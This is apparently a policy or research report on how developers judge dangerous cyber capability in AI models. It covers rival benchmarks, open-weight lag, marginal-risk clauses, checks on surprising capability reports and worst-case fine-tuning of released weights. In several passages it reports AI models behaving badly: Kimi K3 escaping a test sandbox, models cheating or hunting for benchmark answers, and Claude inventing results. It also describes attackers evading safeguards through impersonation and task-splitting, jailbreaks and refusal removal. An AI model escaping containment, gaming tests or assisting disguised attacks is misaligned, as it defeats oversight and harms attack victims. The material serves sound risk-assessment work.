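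If a rival model had specialised training, its success is weak evidence that Model X already has the same skills. It is better evidence of what Model X might learn if an attacker could fine-tune it on similar tasks. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai let GLM-5.3 practise cyber tasks in controlled environments, and that the model scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test built on known software flaws, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5. That score somewhat overstates GLM-5.3's hacking ability. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* finds that, on an index combining many hacking benchmarks, GLM-5.3 matched the level the best closed models had reached 6–7 months earlier.

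Refusals can make a capable model look incapable. CAISI tested the American models with their system-level safeguards turned off, because the public versions might have blocked the tests. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests, but it never refused in ten tasks that involved building exploits. A benchmark with malicious wording would have measured its willingness to comply more than its skill.

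The rival's score may also be wrong for more ordinary reasons. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 scored 5–10% lower in mathematics without a prompt that Z.ai had supplied, so a rival can be under-elicited too. Scores can also be too high. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports an example from tests by the security company Irregular. The rival may also have used more computation. According to Goemans and colleagues, DeepSeek-V3.2 beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens. Model X's developer should read a sample of the rival's transcripts if it can, and compare the two models at the same cost.

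### How distillation affects the comparison

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* reports that after GLM-5.2 came out, researchers suggested it might be a distillation of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, though this was only a suspicion.

If Model Y was trained on Model X's outputs, Model Y's success is unusually strong evidence about what Model X can do. Model Y may have learned to break into practice systems by copying Model X's successful attempts, which would mean Model X could already do it at least some of the time. The evidence is weaker if Model Y was also trained on other models' outputs or practised hacking on its own afterwards, as GLM-5.3 did.

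The inference is much less reliable if Model X is the student, because it may have learned its teacher's answers to common test questions without gaining the ability to sustain a long attack. Its general score would then overstate its hacking ability, and a low score on the 100 tasks might be accurate.

Distillation also makes rival models less independent of one another. Suppose five open-weight models all fail the 100 tasks. This would be reassuring if their developers had worked separately, but if all five were distilled from the same teacher model, they may share a gap that Model X doesn't have.

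A marginal risk comparison can mislead when the comparable model was distilled from the developer's own model. For example, a developer could release Model X, a competitor could distil it into an open-weight model without safeguards, and the developer could then cite that model as proof that Model X adds no risk. The claim might be true by then, but only because Model X was released. When the developer first assesses marginal risk, it should therefore include the risk from models that others could make from Model X's outputs.

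### The gap between open-weight and closed models

Marginal risk depends heavily on open-weight models, because attackers can remove their safeguards and nobody can withdraw the models once they are released. The usual measure of their lag behind closed models is time. For each major open-weight model, Raschka measured the time from the day a publicly available closed model first matched its score on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, a measure of general ability, to the day the open model's weights became public.

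By this method, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, because the lag grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears. Kimi scored 337, while the best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The leading American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

Other estimates of the general gap are similar. Epoch AI put the average since January 2026 at four months, and Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimated 4.4 months from METR's data on the length of tasks models can complete. The gap in hacking seems somewhat wider. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates it at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025.

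| Source | Ability | Open-weight models | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 |
| Raschka | General | Amazon Ergo | 6 |
| Epoch AI | General | Best available since January 2026 | 4 on average |
| Mozilla | Length of tasks | Fitted trend | 4.4 |
| AISI | Hacking | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4–7 |
| Barry | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 |

These figures could be too low if open-weight developers train their models to do well on familiar tests. An older analysis of 17 benchmarks, *How far behind are open models?*, found a gap of 4–6 months on public benchmarks but 8–10 months on private ones. CAISI saw a similar pattern with GLM-5.2. Z.ai placed the model's coding ability between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but the model did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on a private software test. On the other hand, AISI thinks its set-up slightly underestimated the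 open-weight models, because it made no special effort to maximize their performance.

A gap measured in months also leaves out price, which matters to an amateur with $1,000. At advertised prices, one long attempt at a simulated network attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The $1,000 would cover about 12 attempts with Opus 4.6 or about 840 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek V4-Pro got less far on average, but an attacker who needs only one success might still prefer it.

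If open-weight models trail the frontier by even a short time, attackers can't yet get the newest abilities from them, so a frontier developer can't apply the marginal-risk argument to those abilities. The argument is more convincing for a model like Model X if it is well behind the frontier and open-weight models have already overtaken it.

### Clauses about rivals in company policies

Some companies have written marginal risk into their safety policies. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lets it adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would still keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

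Anthropic's October 2024 policy had a similar clause, under which the company might lower its required safeguards if a competitor passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent ones, because Anthropic would then add little to the risk. The company promised that it would in that case acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate. Under its 2026 policy, when the company must delay a model also depends on what competitors have.

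Meta's 2025 framework reserved its highest risk level for a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, so a model could drop out of that level as soon as a rival released one that enabled the same scenario.

Moonshot gave a marginal-risk reason for filtering Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data, saying it aimed not to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". That frontier includes closed models that block hacking requests or are available only to approved customers. An open-weight model could match the best of them without extending the frontier, and still give amateurs far more cyber capability than they had before.

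*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers at Anthropic used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64–100% of simulated attempts. The same techniques failed against Claude models with safeguards. The paper concludes that GLM-5.3 significantly increased the hacking ability available to malicious users, even though Anthropic had built a model with similar abilities months earlier. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in this conclusion, but the reasoning is sound because *B* depends on what attackers can use, not on what exists.

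The main criticism of these clauses is that they allow a race to the bottom. If every developer may go slightly beyond what its rivals have released, each release adds little risk, but the total keeps growing. Five releases that each add 3 points would raise the best freely available score from 25% to 40%. The developer also judges for itself whether a rival's model is comparable, and it would profit from deciding that the model is.

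Defenders of the clauses can reply that strict safeguards on one model achieve little if attackers switch to another, while legitimate users still face the restrictions. Baptista and Chen reported that Z.ai made a related case for releasing GLM-5.3, arguing that open-source developers and small security teams also need advanced defensive tools. OpenAI's conditions also answer part of the criticism, because they require it to stay more protective than its rival. This prevents it from starting a race to the bottom, although it can still weaken its safeguards after its rival does.

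That reply depends on a sound comparison, and a rival may match a model at one stage of an attack but not at another. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) pointed out that researchers can already find, without Mythos, many of the flaws it finds. Epoch AI largely agreed about finding flaws, but judged Mythos Preview a major advance in exploiting them. A developer would add real risk if it relaxed its safeguards on both finding and exploiting flaws because rivals could already find them. It would have even less reason to relax its safeguards on biology, since AISI warns against using its hacking results to draw conclusions about other capabilities.

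## How a report of unexpected dangerous capability is checked

A rival's test score can only suggest that Model X is more capable than its developer thought. A report from somebody who used Model X itself for something it supposedly couldn't do is more direct evidence. But such reports can be wrong or exaggerated, or can attribute a person's work to the model, so somebody has to check them.

### Where the reports come from

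Security researchers and academics often publish their results in detail because they want credit. Ordinary users also post surprising results, but often with too little detail for anyone to repeat them. Developers' threat-intelligence teams search usage logs for misuse, and people investigating a break-in may find signs that the attacker used AI. These teams and investigators see real attacks rather than demonstrations, but they often can't publish everything they know.

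Users find things that testers missed partly because there are so many users. Suppose a model succeeds at a task once in 100 tries. A tester who lets it try ten times has about a 10% chance of seeing a success. If 300 users try once each, there is a 95% chance that at least one will see a success. Users also work on problems they know well, and may recognise a good answer that an automatic scoring system would miss.

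### The Linux flaw found with o3

In 2025 the security researcher Sean Heelan was looking for flaws in part of the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that many servers use. He had already found one by hand and wanted to know whether OpenAI's o3 model could find it too. *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899* (Heelan, 2025) describes giving o3 about 3,300 lines of code 100 times, with no scaffold or tools. o3 found the flaw in 8 runs, Claude Sonnet 3.7 in 3, and the older Sonnet 3.5 in none. Heelan then gave o3 about 12,000 lines. It found the known flaw in only 1 of 100 runs, but its other answers included a similar flaw that he hadn't known about.

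The new flaw was real. NIST's *CVE-2025-37899 Detail*, an entry in the US government's public catalogue of software flaws, records that Linux developers have fixed it. The comparison between models is less certain, because a gap at least as large as 8 to 3 would occur about one time in five even if o3 and Sonnet 3.7 were equally good at the task.

A month earlier, OpenAI had judged that o3 fell short of its High level for cybersecurity, which concerns models that can automate finding and exploiting important flaws. Heelan's discovery didn't contradict that judgement, because he chose the code and told o3 what type of flaw to look for. He also estimated that there was about one useful result for every 50 that were noise. The discovery would have contradicted a claim that o3 couldn't help an expert find new flaws in important software.

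### The espionage campaign

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be Chinese and state-sponsored had used Claude Code to try to break into about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), a handful of the break-ins succeeded, and Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets, built the software around Claude and approved the main steps. Claude sometimes invented results, such as passwords that didn't work, so the attackers had to check its output.

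Outsiders could confirm little of this because the evidence was in Anthropic's logs. According to Heise's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*, the security researcher Kevin Beaumont complained that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that other organisations could look for in their own systems. The day after its announcement, Anthropic corrected a statement that the AI had made thousands of requests per second. It had made thousands of requests, often several per second. MITRE's widely used catalogue of cyberattacks has an entry for the campaign, but the summary closely follows Anthropic's account, so it shouldn't count as separate confirmation.

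Other critics questioned whether the campaign was as significant as Anthropic thought. *Anthropic Cyberattack Report Sparks Controversy* describes the objection that the agents did little more than existing hacking tools could do. In TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked*, security specialist Dan Tentler doubted that attackers were getting results from these models that nobody else could get. Anthropic said the group relied overwhelmingly on standard open-source tools. But AI may still be dangerous if it lets a small team attack 30 organisations at once, even using familiar methods.

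The campaign is weak evidence about the 2024 cyber template's claim, which concerns amateurs with $1,000, because the attackers were well-resourced professionals. Anthropic only predicted that less experienced groups might now be able to carry out similar attacks. The campaign is stronger evidence against relying on refusals, because the attackers got Claude to cooperate by posing as employees of legitimate security firms and dividing the work into tasks that looked harmless on their own.

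### The RSA factoring records

RSA encryption depends on the difficulty of finding the two prime numbers whose product is a much larger number. Researchers measure progress in factoring with a published list of challenge numbers. On 3 September 2026 Eric Lu, an engineer at the AI company Cognition, posted a 130-digit factor of RSA-260, an 862-bit number on the list. The previous record, 829 bits, had stood since 2020. Sixteen days later Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored an 896-bit number with Claude.

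Anybody can check Lu's answer with one division, but that doesn't show how he found it. Lu said he had used "good old paper and pencil", perhaps as a joke. Scientific American's *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?* initially reported that he had apparently used no AI, though it noted conflicting reports from Devin, Cognition's AI agent. Later accounts, including Ivezic's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026), credit Devin.

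*RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) gives both factors of the larger number but doesn't explain how Weis and Claude divided the work. According to *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026), Weis used Claude to adapt existing factoring software to graphics processors (GPUs), and the job took ten days and about 30 GPU-years. Claude's contribution was therefore mainly engineering. These records would count against a claim that coding agents can't help skilled engineers with this kind of work, but not against a claim that an amateur can't break modern RSA encryption, which normally uses numbers of at least 2,048 bits.

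### The checks, in order

It makes sense to begin with the easiest check, which is to establish the exact model version and settings, including the prompt, tools, token budget and number of attempts. Without these details, the developer can't tell whether the report concerns the model its inability claim covers. Weis names only "Claude", and Anthropic's account of the espionage campaign names Claude Code but not the model version.

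Heelan gave far more detail and published his prompts. However, he had deleted the original code file and didn't repeat the experiment with the replacement he made. His results for the 100 runs also add up to 102, perhaps because one run could produce several bug reports. None of this casts doubt on the new flaw, but it could matter to somebody trying to reproduce the 8% success rate.

Next, somebody else should try to reproduce the result with the same model and set-up. If the true success rate is 8%, they need 36 runs for a 95% chance of at least one success, so ten failures would prove very little. If the rate is 1%, they need about 300 runs. A success with a different model doesn't reproduce the result. In August 2025, a social media post collected by the security company Intruder announced that a tool called Slice could help GPT-5 reliably rediscover Heelan's first flaw. This is useful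 evidence about GPT-5 with Slice, but it doesn't confirm o3's score.

Because nobody can lawfully repeat a real espionage campaign, the developer could give the same model and tools to a red team on a practice network. The victims could also compare the developer's account with their own records.

The third check is a baseline, in which people with similar skills, time and money should attempt the same task with ordinary tools instead of the model. For the first RSA record, an expert's estimate is a rough substitute. Thomé, a member of the team that set the 2020 record, told Scientific American that factoring RSA-260 should take about three times as much computation as the 2020 number and was "certainly feasible". Existing methods would probably have been enough, although nobody had announced a success in six years.

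Heelan's work provides a small comparison with an expert working alone. He had proposed an inadequate fix for the first flaw without realizing it. Some of o3's answers described that shortcoming, so he might have written a better fix with the model's help. But he doubted he would have read all its answers carefully enough to find the good ones.

The developer should then search for the answer in the training data, the model's memory and anything the model could look up. A model that recalls a dangerous procedure may still be dangerous, but recall is weak evidence of how it would handle a new problem. Since Heelan's second flaw was previously unknown, o3 probably hadn't memorised it. Anyone who repeats his test on a newer model has to check whether that model learned the answer from his post.

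The fifth check is how much of the work people did. The developer can test this by removing the human contributions one at a time to see when the model starts to fail. Hours are a poor measure. In one sequence that Anthropic described, Claude worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes, but the operator decided whether to go ahead with the attack, and those minutes don't include the time it took to build the software around Claude. The developer should also consider which contributions others can copy. Heelan needed expertise to write his prompts, but anyone can now reuse them.

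Last, the developer has to decide whether the result matters to one of its risk models. If a GPU costs $1 an hour, 30 GPU-years would cost about $260,000, far beyond an amateur's budget of $1,000. Weis thought many organisations with large numbers of GPUs could now break 1,024-bit keys, so the result matters more to a risk model with a well-funded attacker and a target that uses old equipment. Heelan's second experiment used about 10 million tokens of input, which an amateur could probably afford. An amateur would find it harder to recognise the one real flaw among 50 bad leads.

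### The dispute over Anthropic's CRISPR-like discovery

Even a harmless result can be hard to attribute to a model. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists adapted for editing genes. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, said the finding was essentially the same as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. Hunt (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* that Mestre didn't allege deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested.

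Anthropic replied that it hadn't trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team couldn't read them, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). Outsiders can't easily check either statement. Two groups may also have reached the same result independently, as often happens in science.

If this discovery had been dangerous, the amount of human guidance would affect which inability claim it contradicted. If the agents directed the search themselves, that would be evidence that an amateur might get the same result, whereas a search guided closely by Anthropic's biologists would show only what experts can do with the model. An outside reviewer would need the full prompts, a record of every human intervention, and access to the training data. It might be easier to give the same agents a similar problem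 whose answer nobody has shared with Claude.

### How far a single report should change the estimate

Suppose the developer of Model X thinks there is a 5% chance that the model has a certain dangerous capability. A user then reports that it does. The developer judges that a report of this quality would be 80% likely if the capability were real and 10% likely if it weren't. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the capability is real is now

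(0.05 × 0.8) / (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.1) = 0.04 / 0.135 ≈ 30%

This is enough to justify a re-test, which might cost a few thousand dollars, but not to withdraw a product that many people rely on. The report is still more likely to be wrong than right, and a re-test may show which within days. If the re-test would take months, or the possible harm were extreme, the developer should restrict the relevant uses while it investigates.

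Suppose the re-test would detect a real capability 90% of the time and give a false alarm 2% of the time. A positive result would raise the probability that the model has the capability from 30% to 95%, and the developer could no longer defend the inability claim. A negative result would lower the probability to 4%, slightly below the original estimate.

The 10% figure is the hardest to judge. If thousands of people are trying to get surprising results from a model, somebody will almost certainly post a false one, so a vague post should barely change the estimate. The developer should also avoid counting the same evidence twice. A second, independent report of the same quality would raise the probability from 30% to 77%, but ten news articles about the first report should leave it at 30%.

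### Disclosure channels and legal protection

Linux maintainers needed to know about the flaw Heelan discovered, and the software industry has well-established ways to report and catalogue flaws. OpenAI and other AI developers needed to know that o3 could find it, but that information had no equally established channel. Heelan published that finding on his blog.

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposed a more organised system for reporting flaws. Researchers would follow agreed rules and use a standard form, which would make the flaws easier to reproduce and prioritise. Developers would offer researchers legal protection and run disclosure programmes covering many types of flaw, borrowing from the "bug bounties" that software companies pay. Shared infrastructure would pass each report to others the flaw might affect. A report of a dangerous capability could go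 to the developers of comparable models, who could then test their own.

Researchers need protection because testing for dangerous capabilities often requires them to break a developer's terms of use, for example by asking a model to help with hacking. They may lose their accounts or be sued. Since 2022 the US Justice Department's policy has been not to prosecute good-faith security research under the main federal anti-hacking law, but this doesn't stop a company from suing. The EU Code's protections for evaluators bind only companies that have signed it.

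Developers can't exempt everyone who claims to be doing research, because the attackers in the espionage campaign made the same claim. They could exempt researchers who register in advance, use named accounts and test only systems they have permission to attack. Registration would exclude some of the users who find dangerous capabilities by accident, so developers should also accept reports from people who haven't registered.

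### When the evidence is itself dangerous

Researchers can usually publish a software flaw safely once people have had time to install a fix. Some evidence stays dangerous to publish for much longer, because a harmful biological design may have no fix and organisations can take years to replace their encryption.

Anthropic and OpenAI faced this problem while testing unreleased models. Working separately, they found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) said the companies had promptly told the US government and restricted access to the findings. They are not publishing their methods or exactly when they made the discoveries.

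*Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reported that US agencies had confirmed on 2 December that AI companies had disclosed such discoveries, and had said there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Outsiders still can't carry out most of the checks, because they don't know how much of the work the researchers did or whether any released model could do the same. The companies' plans to replace their own vulnerable encryption offer some indirect evidence. Both are moving the replacement from several years away to the first half of 2027, which suggests that they take the findings seriously.

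Secrecy also encourages exaggeration. The headline *NSA Says AI Labs Have Broken Major Encryption Protocols* (Tangermann, 2026) claimed more than the agencies had said.

A panel of trusted experts can check evidence before the public sees it. On 16 November 2026 Anthropic gave several outside cryptographers its results on lattice cryptography, which underlies some of the new standards meant to resist quantum computers. The cryptographers belong to the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), which Newsroom America's *Anthropic Reports Advance in Lattice Cryptography, Says Current Security Systems Unaffected* (2026) describes as a newly formed panel of 21 experts. Two weeks later, CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) concluded that Anthropic's attack would become important if engineers scaled the standards up in a certain way. The attack needs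 vastly more computation against the current standards than the best earlier attacks, which were already impractical.

Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, also found that the results don't break lattice-based cryptography. Ryan could check this because Anthropic had published the results. If a developer keeps its results secret, the public has to trust the panel, so the developer shouldn't choose the panel's members.

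Sometimes a developer can prove a result without revealing the method, as Lu's factor did for RSA-260. Cryptographers could also prepare harmless encrypted messages and ask the developer to decode them. This test works only if the attack is already practical, and it doesn't show how much of the work the model did.

CIRG also asks AI companies to share what they tried, which systems resisted attack and how much effort they devoted to each. Failed attempts are usually safer to publish than successful ones, and they are the evidence an inability claim depends on. If a developer recorded its failures this way, someone who later received a report of an unexpected success could see whether the user had tried something new or just tried more often.

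## What can still be observed once the weights are public

Anthropic's account of the 2025 espionage campaign relied on the company's own logs. If the attackers had run an open-weight model on their own computers, no AI company would have had logs of the activity.

### What the developer gives up

A developer that hosts a model can examine prompts and usage logs, link suspicious requests to an account and close the account. It can also patch the safeguards or withdraw the model. It can do none of this for copies of published weights that run elsewhere. For example, Forkast, a news site, points out that people can mirror the 1.4 terabytes of weights for Moonshot's Kimi K3 and run the model on machines cut off from the internet.

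Moonshot can still monitor use of its models through its own apps. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that K3's licence requires certain businesses that sell access to the model to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot. But the licence exempts internal use, so a group that used K3 only internally could comply with it without telling Moonshot anything.

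A model's size also affects whether anyone besides the user logs its use. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, far too many for a home computer, so an amateur with $1,000 would probably use a hosting company, which could keep the logs that Moonshot lacks. Much smaller models run on ordinary computers, where nobody else keeps a log.

Four of the twelve field indicators proposed earlier for the cyber template depend at least partly on usage logs, product plans or the ability to take the system offline. The other eight can still be used once the weights are public, and some become easier to use because outsiders can test the model without the developer's permission.

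### The signals that remain

| Signal | What it could show about an inability claim | How private use escapes it |
|---|---|---|
| Download counts | Roughly how widely the model has spread, but nothing about what it can do | One download can supply any number of copies |
| Published fine-tunes and merges (models made by combining the weights of several others) | Whether further training or merging raises the score | Attackers can keep their versions |
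| Leaderboards and outside tests | The best public score with a known set-up | Nobody has to submit a result |
| Code repositories | A new scaffold that the developer can try | Private code doesn't appear |
| Forums | An early report of a surprising success | Criminals can use closed groups |
| Malware samples | That attackers are using the model, if the code calls it or contains its prompts | Code that a model helped to write may carry no trace of it |
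| Incident reports | That the claim may already be false | Victims may not notice the attack or know which model the attacker used |

Published fine-tunes are probably the most useful of these, because the developer can download them and repeat its own tests. Suppose Model X's developer had released the weights, and the best of 40 public fine-tunes scored 34% on the 100 tasks. The claim would have at most 6 points of margin left. The developer would still know nothing about unpublished fine-tunes.

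Many modified versions of open-weight models exist to remove refusals. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) warns that a model's safety properties do not automatically pass to its derivatives. CTC Sentinel (2026), West Point's counter-terrorism journal, describes a pilot benchmark that found almost no guardrails on "abliterated" models, which are altered to stop them refusing. Such a model isn't necessarily more capable than the original, but a developer who claims that a model lacks a dangerous capability should base the claim on tests of a version that doesn't refuse.

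Incident reports can provide other evidence. The OECD incident database entry *Chinese AI Model Kimi K3 Escapes UK Cybersecurity Sandbox* (2026) describes how K3 exploited a configuration error during a security test and reached the internet. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that K3 was looking for a benchmark's answers. The incident suggests that K3 could gain access its testers thought they had withheld, and that some of its test scores might be too high. But the escape became known because researchers were watching, and a similar one on a criminal's computer would probably not enter any database.

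### Why the burden moves to testing before release

A claim about a hosted model only has to hold until the developer has run its next test and responded. Nobody can stop people from using downloaded copies, so the margin for an open-weight model has to cover every later gain in capability. Under the earlier assumptions about Model X, its margin could run out after five months. The developer could then warn people, but it could not make the claim true again by removing a tool or limiting access.

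The developer also has to consider more enhancements, because anyone who downloads the model can fine-tune it with any data and any method. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) concludes that developers are under considerable pressure to get their pre-release work right because they cannot recall a released model. In the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), which accompanied two open-weight models, OpenAI argued that a developer should test a reasonable range of the modifications a malicious party could make, including fine-tuning.

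### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

OpenAI tried this on the larger of the two gpt-oss models before releasing them in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe playing an attacker with technical expertise, good training software and millions of dollars' worth of computing time. The attacker could not build a comparable model from scratch, but could give gpt-oss a lot of extra training.

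OpenAI's researchers first used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for the desired behaviour, to make gpt-oss comply with dangerous requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, with little effect on its general abilities. They then trained one version on biology questions with a web browser, and another on 264 capture-the-flag challenges with a browser and hacking tools. They kept the professional-level challenges for the final test and blocked websites that contained solutions.

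The biology version improved substantially, partly because it had stopped refusing. It beat OpenAI's o3, which the company had judged to be below its High level, by one point on one of OpenAI's own tests and did worse on the others. On four tests from the non-profit SecureBio, it was about level with o3 on average, and 3–5 points ahead of the open-weight DeepSeek R1 with a browser. It did worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols.

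The hacking version of gpt-oss barely improved: its gain on professional-level challenges was within the margin of error, and every version scored below o3. None of the models, including o3, completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints, so those tests could not show which model was closest to succeeding. Trying other training methods and letting the model choose between several possible actions added at most 4 points.

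Repeated attempts helped more, but slowly. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 tries per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. An attacker searching open-source code for flaws might be able to make that many attempts, but on a live network, hundreds of failed attempts would probably alert the defenders.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and concluded that even the fine-tuned models did not reach High capability in either field. The study is a much better basis for an open release than a refusal rate, because it tests a version of the model that attackers could plausibly make. Other developers can also copy its method.

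Wallace and colleagues acknowledged several reasons their tests might have missed something. Their training data was fairly small and contained no examples of undiscovered real-world flaws. They used simple scaffolds and did not try giving gpt-oss further general training on the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out. They also fine-tuned only their own model, so they probably underestimated what attackers could get from its open-weight rivals, which would make gpt-oss's marginal risk look larger than it was.

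The reasons for the hacking failures raise a bigger concern about whether the claim still holds. Gpt-oss often managed its time badly, mishandled tools or abandoned promising approaches. These are general weaknesses that a better scaffold might reduce, unlike missing knowledge of a particular kind of attack. People have had sixteen months since the release to build such scaffolds. OpenAI kept the fine-tuned weights private, so outsiders can't run the same models in a new scaffold, but they can fine-tune the public version themselves.

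### Removing dangerous material from training data

A developer can also try to reduce the dangerous ability that others could draw out of a model. OpenAI filtered hazardous biological material from gpt-oss's training data and roughly halved the data from several other biology-related sources. To see whether the halving had any effect, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, which had similar general ability but was trained on the full amount. After both models were trained not to refuse, they did about equally well in biology.

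This is less surprising than it sounds, because a fact that appears in a thousand documents will still appear in about five hundred after the developer discards half of them. Wallace and colleagues suggested that attackers might therefore gain little by training gpt-oss on more biology. But the comparison supports this only for the kind of data OpenAI halved, not for the hazardous documents it filtered out.

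Removing the knowledge thoroughly looks more promising. In the *Deep Ignorance* experiments, O'Brien and colleagues filtered out biology knowledge, and fine-tuning largely failed to restore it. However, their models had only about 0.2% as many parameters as Kimi K3, and an attacker with more data might have restored more of it. The models could also still use the missing information when it was in the prompt, so filtering better supports a claim about a model working from memory than one about a model with a browser.

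Filtering is likely to work less well for hacking. Knowledge of a dangerous organism may be concentrated in a limited set of documents, but anyone who understands software well already has much of what it takes to break it. A developer can't remove that understanding without ruining the model's ability to program.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot's latest open-weight model is a test of how much filtering can achieve. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot saw the model's hacking ability rise steadily with more training. Moonshot traced this to security material in the general training data and security tasks in the reinforcement learning, and filtered out both for the open release.

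Moonshot tested the filtered model and an unfiltered version internally on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. Each model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had three attempts to build an exploit that could run any code on the target. The unfiltered version solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the filtered version, which was the one released, solved 81%. The original K3 had solved 33.3%, according to Constantin.

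Filtering therefore removed only about a sixth of the improvement since K3. An attacker might also make up the difference by making more attempts at each task. If every task were equally hard and each attempt independent, a model that solved 81% of tasks in three attempts would solve 89% in four and 94% in five. Real tasks vary in difficulty, so the gain would be smaller, but a few extra attempts are easy to make.

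K3.1 Pro scored 81%, so Moonshot could hardly argue that it can't build exploits. Moonshot argues from marginal risk instead. It reports that DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model, scored 85.7% on the same test. The filtered K3.1 Pro therefore didn't raise the best score available from open weights, while the unfiltered version would have raised it by almost 5 points. Maier notes that outsiders can't check these comparisons because the benchmark is internal.

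Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the new model as K3 with substantially more post-training. Moonshot had already published K3's weights, and further training raised the model's score from 33.3% to 81%, or to 90.5% with the security data left in. Anyone who had claimed in the summer that K3 lacked this ability would have needed to limit the claim to attackers who couldn't afford such training.

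By contrast, OpenAI's extra training hardly changed gpt-oss's hacking scores, perhaps because OpenAI had already trained the model extensively and spent much less on the additional round than Moonshot did. Moonshot has not disclosed what its training cost, so it's hard to say who else could have done it. An amateur couldn't, but a government or another AI company might. OpenAI's result is therefore weak evidence that fine-tuning adds little to open-weight models in general.

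The weights of K3.1 Pro became public on 4 November, but no independent test of its hacking ability seems to have appeared by early December. UK AISI and CAISI tested K3, which is much weaker on Moonshot's own measure, before its weights came out. They found that K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in The Last Ones, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, and that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. The way Moonshot hosted K3 limited them to a selection of their tests.

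### Outside scrutiny without recall

Supporters of open release argue that it lets many more researchers audit a model, try different approaches to safety and work together to find its weaknesses. Moonshot adds that open models help organisations check their own software, including old systems that rarely get a security review.

What happened with K3 gives the first argument some support. The security company Irregular ran its own copy and described the results in *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. K3 was the first open-weight model to solve one of Irregular's multi-stage attack scenarios, but it solved none of the harder tasks on real targets. The UK's AISI also planned to give K3 the same cyber tests as other open-weight models once it had the weights, according to the newsletter Import AI (2026). Outsiders with the weights can remove refusals, fine-tune the model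 and run it for as long as they like, which makes them more likely to discover that the original tests missed something.

Once a model's weights are public, the developer can't withdraw them. If Irregular found that a hosted model was dangerous, the developer could restrict it the same day. With an open-weight model, the same finding helps only if somebody else can act on it, for instance by fixing the vulnerable software. This works reasonably well for hacking, where defenders can use the model too, and much less well for biological weapons, where a defence might take years to develop. In its work on open models' hacking ability, AISI described "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", as quoted in The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

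Some of this scrutiny could happen before release. Moonshot offered K3 as a hosted model for up to 11 days before the weights were due, and K3.1 Pro for 12. The AISI and CAISI assessment of K3 came out four days before the deadline for its weights, which left little time to act on any worrying findings. If Moonshot gave selected evaluators the weights a month or two in advance, they could try fine-tuning and long runs while the company could still cancel the release. The evaluators would miss some of what thousands of users later find, and a leak from any of them would have the same effect as publication.

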